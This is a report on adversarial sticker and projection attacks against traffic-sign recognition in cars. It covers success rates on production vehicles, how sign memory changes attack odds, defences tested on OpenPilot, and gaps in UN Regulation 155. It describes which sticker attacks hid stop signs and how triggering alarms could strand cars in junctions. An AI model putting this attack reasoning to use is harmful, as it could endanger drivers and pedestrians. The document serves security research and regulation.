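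If no answer comes, the car can stop where it is. Stopping protects its passengers from whatever the car has failed to recognise, but makes the car an obstacle. During the power cut, one stationary Waymo blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to text messages from the mayor quoted in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that cars were still causing traffic jams in November 2026, when several could not get through flooded streets.

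Pulling over is usually better than stopping in the lane, but the car must then find a free space and cross other traffic using a vision system that the alarm has just marked as unreliable. Lidar can help because it can detect an empty stretch of kerb without recognising signs.

### Alarms that an attacker provokes

If the car brakes whenever its anomaly detector raises an alarm, an attacker may not need to fool the network, because a pattern that raises the alarm has the same effect as making the network detect a stop sign that isn't there. Such a pattern is often easier to make. If a system accepts a label only when five networks agree, an attacker must fool all five in the same way to get a wrong label accepted, but only one to raise an alarm. Certified detection has the same weakness, since changing the label of a single masked copy of the image is enough to raise an alarm.

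A strict rule therefore makes it harder for an attacker to cause a wrong label but easier to trigger an alarm. The attacker can choose whichever does more damage, so designers have to judge the defence by the worse of the two outcomes. If the car responds to an alarm by stopping in the middle of a junction, the defence may have made the car easier to attack.

Wu and colleagues note that in AdROD's on-demand mode, a false detection can start the ensemble if the tracker picks it up before it disappears. The ensemble then searches for an object that never existed until the system switches it off. An attacker might cause this deliberately by briefly projecting a stop sign. Each frame could take up to 13 times as long as usual to process while the ensemble runs, and the defence might not respond if a patch hides a real sign just after the ensemble switches off. Wu and colleagues did not test this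 attack because their study excludes invented objects.

People can already stop a car by standing in front of it, but a sticker works with nobody present and affects every car that passes. A few stickers at busy junctions could cause a surge in requests like the one that delayed Waymo's operators during the power cut.

Designers can reduce the reward for such an attack by having the car respond mildly at first and brake hard only with independent evidence. For example, a car could slow slightly when a sign looks manipulated, and stop only if the lidar also detects an obstacle or the map shows a stop sign there. This gives up some protection, because the car would only slow down for a manipulated temporary stop sign that isn't on the map.

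An operator can also record where alarms occur. Many false alarms from glare or passing shadows would be scattered across the city, while a sticker would set off alarms at the same spot on every trip, so a repair crew could find and remove it. Faded signs and unusual murals would also produce clusters, which somebody would have to inspect.

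## Tests on production vehicles and what the rules require

Manufacturers keep the networks in their cars secret, so outside researchers test a production car by putting up a manipulated sign, driving past it and watching the dashboard. Two studies of sign attacks, from 2022 and 2024, each tried this on one car model with a single run per attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, on four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but the team agreed with the manufacturers not to identify them and calls them C1 to C4.

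### Thirty attacks on four cars

Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks, which used stickers meant to stop the car from detecting a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. The sticker designs came from three earlier studies, RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). All three attacks had already transferred between research networks. The team had no access to the cars' networks, so they optimised each pattern separately on two substitutes, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

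The code for the attacks had not been released, so the team rebuilt the attacks themselves. On the networks from the original studies, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with the published 60.5%. Weaknesses in the rebuilt attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

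C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limits, and C2 recognises both. The team tested these five pairs of car and sign with three attacks and two substitute networks, which makes 30 combinations. They ran each combination three times on the empty roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign. Without stickers, every car displayed every sign it recognises in all three runs.

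| Car and sign | Attacks that hid the sign, out of 6 | Car remembers a sign that has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 0 | No |
| C2, stop sign | 2 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 0 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 0 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit | 0 | Yes |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect in any run. The other two, RP2 built on Faster R-CNN and SIB built on YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from C2 every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfers to other networks in the original studies.

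Those earlier transfer rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate, at 89.8%, and its developers had used it to fool a commercial car, but it never worked on any of these four. One version of RP2, the attack with the lowest rate (18.9%), worked every time against C2's stop-sign recognition.

Three runs per combination are too few to rule out that some of the 28 combinations sometimes work. An attack that works 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row in 6% of cases. But it is unlikely that all 28 work even 10% of the time. If they did, and the runs were independent, the chance of 84 failures in a row would be about 1 in 7,000.

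Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This is probably too high, because they counted all sales of five brands, including the one they did not test, and assumed that every model of a brand uses the same system.

The average is also less relevant to an attacker who has chosen a target. Someone who wants to hide stop signs from C2 can rent one, try six stickers on a quiet road and keep the two that work. The low overall rate means a sticker is unlikely to affect many makes of car at once.

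### Signs that stay in memory

The team suspected that the cars were doing more than reading each frame. To test this, they showed a stationary car a roadside sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every trial as if the sign were still there. C2 displayed the stop sign until the car had passed its position, and all three cars displayed the new speed limit when they passed where the sign had stood. C1 did not retain the stop sign in any trial.

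In spatial memorization, the car stores a sign's type and position. Unlike a tracker, it keeps this entry until the car has passed that position, however long that takes.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store it. To make the car report a sign that does not exist, it has to work only once. If the car has m separate chances, and an attack succeeds at chance j with probability hⱼ (hiding) or aⱼ (appearing), the probabilities for the whole approach are

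P(sign stays hidden) = h₁ · h₂ · … · hₘ,

P(false sign is stored) = 1 − (1 − a₁) · (1 − a₂) · … · (1 − aₘ).

The number of chances is m = d/(v · t), where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. The table compares a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance with an appearing attack that works 10% of the time:

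| Chances | Strong hiding attack succeeds | Weak appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

With ten chances, the weak appearing attack is nearly twice as likely to succeed as the strong hiding attack. Wang and colleagues use two to five chances in their example, because the cars stored a sign within one second and a driver usually has a sign in view for at least two to five seconds. With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, a hiding attack succeeds in 3% of approaches and an appearing attack in 97%.

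The formulas treat the chances as independent, which exaggerates the effect. A sticker that hides the sign at 20 metres will probably also hide it at 19. If every chance had the same outcome, memory would make no difference and the rates would stay at 90% and 10%. Real approaches to a sign fall between these two cases.

The low test speed also favoured the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, but at 30 mph it takes less than four. If a car needs one second to store a sign, the strong hiding attack in the table would succeed in about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. Some stickers that failed on the car park roof might therefore work in ordinary traffic.

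### Old attacks measured again

Wang and colleagues then applied the formulas to printed attacks that they had measured outdoors in six distance bands, from 0 to 30 metres. They averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of 0.05 to 1 second. In the first comparison, the attacker knows the network:

| Hiding attack | Average success over the distance bands | Lowest band | Success against a car with memory |
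|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The RP2 attack hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so a car that remembers signs it has detected would store it at that range. The SIB attack kept much of its effect against such cars because there was no range at which it failed so often. When the team transferred the attacks to six other networks, the average success rate was 39.1% without memory and 12.6% with it.

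The study that introduced SIB also includes an appearing attack. Averaged over distance, the hiding attack is about three times as effective as the appearing attack against a known network. With memory, the appearing attack is more effective, succeeding in 87.6% of approaches against a known network and 64.2% after transfer, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for the hiding attack. The cars' resistance to hiding stickers is therefore no evidence that they would resist a false sign, which Wang and colleagues did not test on them.

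For wrong-class attacks, the effect of memory depends on how the car handles conflicting readings of a sign, which the tests did not reveal. If a sticker makes a 30 mph sign look like 80 mph only at close range, a car that keeps its first reading would store the correct limit, but a car that replaces it with later readings would store the wrong one.

### Ordinary design as a defence

Spatial memorization probably exists for the driver's convenience. A new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards, so a car has to remember the limit until it reaches the sign, and a stop sign matters until the car has passed it. Protection against hiding attacks is a side effect and requires almost no computing time.

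Memory also changes what a dedicated defence has to achieve. Against a hiding attack, an ensemble needs to recover the sign only once during the approach, for long enough for the car to store it. AdROD failed on about a third of the frames in recordings made by another party, which a car with memory might tolerate. Against an appearing attack, the defence has to reject the false sign every time the car could store it. If the car has ten independent opportunities to do so, an anomaly detector that rejects the sign 90% of the time still lets it into memory in 65% of approaches.

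Memory can't fully explain the low success rate, because all six attacks failed on C1, which has no memory for stop signs, while two succeeded on C2, which does. C1's network may differ more from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN than C2's does, or C1 may have an effective defence. Testing a car from outside can't show whether attacks failed because of an ensemble, an anomaly detector, adversarial training or an unusual network that these patterns don't affect.

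It also does not explain why C2's stop-sign recognition was more vulnerable than most research networks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or that newer network designs take years to reach production. The first explanation is plausible, because a higher confidence threshold suppresses false signs but also makes real ones easier to hide. A stored map probably did not cause the attacks to fail, since no map would show temporary signs on a car park roof.

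The test also measured only what appeared on the dashboard, so it did not show whether any of the cars would have braked. None of the attackers knew the system they were attacking.

### A real car in 2019

The first successful test on a commercial system had a much higher success rate, for reasons that make the two results hard to compare. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics supplier Harman altered speed limit signs so that a car would read a different limit. They restricted the changes to shades of grey, which look like wear or sun damage.

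The team expected fewer than 5% of their sign designs to work on an unknown system, so they selected the most promising before printing any. They displayed about 1,500 designs on a television screen, photographed them from several distances and angles, and ran the photographs through a classifier they had not used to make the designs. About 100 designs fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it read the ordinary sign correctly. The team chose some of these by hand, printed them at full size and set them up on a test track in the Negev desert. They drove past at 30 to 70 km/h in changing light and read the car's output from its internal data network.

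About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those worked on almost every lap. Some signs unexpectedly froze the sign recognition system for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues also counted as a successful attack. They counted an attack as a failure if the car did not react to the sign, since ignoring a suspicious sign can be a sensible defence. Wang and colleagues would have counted this as a successful hiding attack.

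The drop from 40% to 6.7% is therefore not evidence that cars improved between 2019 and 2025, because the 2019 figure describes one unnamed car, a different kind of attack and signs that had already passed a difficult test. It does show how much an attacker can gain by selecting designs in advance with ordinary equipment such as a television and a camera.

### Defences on OpenPilot's network

OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma.ai, can be examined more closely because its code is published. It uses a network called Supercombo to find lane lines and estimate the distance to the car in front. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the area around that car in recorded driving videos and measured how much the distance estimate changed.

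Random noise had little effect, causing an average error of 0.3 metres in the estimated distance when the car in front was within 20 metres. The strongest attack, a multi-step search called Auto-PGD, caused an average error of 34.5 metres at that range. A car 15 metres ahead would then seem to be about 50 metres away, and the system would have no reason to brake.

In the table, positive errors mean that the car in front seems too far away, and negative errors that it seems too close. The diffusion model is a generative network that rebuilds a clean image from the attacked one:

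| Defence against Auto-PGD | Error within 20 m | Error at 60 to 80 m | Added time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +34.5 m | +8.5 m | none |
| Median filter | +25.6 m | +2.2 m | about 20 ms |
| Reduced colour depth | +28.9 m | +0.9 m | about 20 ms |
| Random changes such as resizing | +5.0 m | −21.3 m | about 20 ms |
| Adversarial training on four attacks | +5.8 m | +1.5 m | none |
| Diffusion model | +5.0 m | −3.8 m | 1 to 2 s |

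Randomly changing the image appears to be an excellent defence at close range, but it makes distant cars seem more than 20 metres closer than they are. The error at long range was about the same under all four attacks, including harmless noise, so the defence itself must cause most of it. A car with this defence might brake for traffic that is still far ahead. The diffusion model is much too slow, so adversarial training is the best overall choice in this test.

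Under random noise, the adversarially trained network underestimated distances of 60 to 80 metres by an average of 43 metres, although its errors at that range were at most 1.5 metres under the three real attacks. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off for robustness at close range. A fault in the data or the training run seems at least as likely, because the errors under the real attacks do not show the same pattern.

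They also tested stop-sign detection, but with YOLOv8 instead of OpenPilot's network. Training on RP2 stickers alone made the detector worse against a one-step attack, with an mAP of 40.8% compared with 72.7% for the undefended detector. Training on a mixture of attacks raised mAP under the one-step attack to 88.6%, but lowered it under RP2 from 89.0% to 82.0%. The diffusion model did best, with an mAP of at least 93.7% under every attack. These attacks may have been poorly tuned, since random noise reduced the undefended detector's mAP further (to 70.5%) than Auto-PGD did (to 95.1%).

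None of the defences is an ensemble or an anomaly detector, but feature squeezing uses two of them, the median filter and reduced colour depth, to detect attacks. The distance results suggest that they might do so here too. Within 20 metres, the median filter changed the average distance estimate by about 9 metres on images attacked with Auto-PGD, but by only 0.3 metres on images with random noise. A detector could raise an alarm when the estimates with and without the filter differ by several metres. Nobody has tested this on OpenPilot, and an attacker who knew about the filter could look for a pattern that survives it.

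All these results come from recorded images, so they do not show how such errors would build up in a moving car.

### What is known about shipped defences and attacks on the road

Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. At least 13 offer sign recognition with a camera behind the windscreen. For 12 of those 13, including every brand in the test, the documents mention no map or sensor besides the camera. Manuals are written for drivers, so they are unlikely to mention an ensemble or an attack detector even if the car has one. The two tests on production cars did not identify such a defence but could not rule one out. The figures for AdROD, PercepGuard and the other designs therefore describe research systems, and it is unclear how many of their ideas carmakers already use.

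The two tests also took place where no traffic could be affected, so they do not document an attack on a public road. Recent press reports do not document one either. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, Ismail (2026) describes the attack with misleading text on signs, which researchers demonstrated in simulation and on a miniature car. Ismail says the attack does not necessarily endanger existing self-driving cars yet. Benchmark.pl's *Nakleił na Toyotę Yaris "pelerynę niewidkę". AI nie wiedziała, co widzi* (2026) concerns a Toyota Yaris covered in a pattern meant to confuse image recognition. This was a demonstration on a parked or moving object, not a recorded attack on another vehicle's driving system.

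A lack of recorded attacks would be weak evidence that none have happened. A driver whose dashboard fails to show a stop sign will usually stop anyway and never report it. If there is a crash, investigators can recognise a sticker attack only if the car has stored the camera images or somebody examines the sign before it is cleaned. Regulation partly determines whether cars keep these images.

### UN Regulation No. 155

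The main international rule on vehicle cyber security is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its third supplement has been in force since 10 January 2025. In countries that apply the regulation, a manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its security procedures and a separate approval for each type of vehicle. The United States, where Wang and colleagues tested their cars, does not apply it.

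For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test whether the protection works. The vehicle must have measures to detect and prevent cyber-attacks, and to provide data for analysing attempted or successful ones. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report new attacks to the approval authority and confirm that its protection still works.

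An annex lists threats that every assessment must cover, from stolen encryption keys to infected USB sticks. It does not include altered traffic signs, adversarial patches or projected images. "Spoofing" in this list means sending false messages, such as fake satellite-positioning signals or fake warnings from other vehicles.

Two entries come close to covering adversarial misclassification: interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor. But the countermeasure listed for physical manipulation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which does not protect against someone who puts a sticker on a public sign without touching the car.

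The annex also notes that comparing data from different sources could reduce the risk from manipulated sensor data, which is the idea behind the consistency checks between camera, lidar and map. However, this measure is optional, and the annex lists it under threats such as falsified mileage and driving data.

The list is a minimum, since the manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk". If its assessment includes adversarial patches, the duties to protect, test and monitor apply, and the manufacturer must replace any listed countermeasure that does not fit the risk with one that does. If the manufacturer leaves patches out, it would be up to the approval authority to object, and the regulation does not settle whether they must be included. The authority could argue that patches threaten the vehicle's functions. The manufacturer could reply that the regulation defines cyber security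 as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and that a sticker does not attack those components.

The regulation sets no maximum attack success rate or false alarm rate, even for manufacturers that consider adversarial patches, and does not require tests with an informed attacker. Approval authorities choose their own criteria and share them through a UN database, and their tests concentrate on risks that the manufacturer has rated as high. A manufacturer could cite the 28 failed combinations to justify a low rating, although two attacks in the same study never failed.

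Changes under discussion in spring 2026 would not close this gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a UN task force was considering vehicles built in several stages, separately approved components and which authority issues certificates. Britain also proposed covering risks from companies that operate automated vehicles, because a hacked operator could send a vehicle unauthorised requests.

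### Rules for automated driving and the ISO standards

The newest UN rules apply to vehicles that drive themselves. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that UNECE's forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026. They consist of UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, and a Global Technical Regulation that countries can turn into national rules. China's representative said in January 2026 that the country was basing its regulation on the draft and adding more detailed provisions.

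Both texts rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system, test its vehicles in simulation, on a track and on the road, and monitor them after they go on sale. An account on GlobalAutoRegs of the March 2026 session describes the drafts as relying more on this kind of evidence than on pass-or-fail tests.

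A safety case can include new attacks on cameras as researchers publish them. A fixed set of test stickers would soon be out of date, and manufacturers could train their networks on it, even though many trained defences perform poorly on unfamiliar patches. But the quality of a safety case depends on which attacks the manufacturer thinks of and how hard it tries to defeat its own system. Ensemble developers have repeatedly published high robustness figures that outside teams then reduced to almost nothing, and an authority that only reviews documents could accept such figures as evidence.

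Guidance may make the expectations more specific. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a draft, due for discussion in September 2026, that is meant to explain what evidence manufacturers should provide and help authorities apply the rules consistently.

Manufacturers also organise this evidence using voluntary standards, which treat accidents and attacks separately. ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as when low sun prevents a camera system from detecting a pedestrian. It excludes cyber security threats. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024, covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs of AI components in road vehicles. Deliberate attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434, the cyber security standard. According to the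 British approval body's page *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the requirements of Regulation No. 155 map closely to that standard.

A misread sign can fall on either side of this division. If a maintenance crew's sticker makes the network read 30 km/h as 80 km/h, the error is a weakness of the intended function and falls under ISO 21448. If an attacker optimises a sticker to cause the same error, it is a security matter, often handled by a different department with different methods. Regulation No. 155 lists both the cyber security standard and the earlier version of ISO 21448 as examples of relevant expertise for approval staff, which suggests that they should know both fields.
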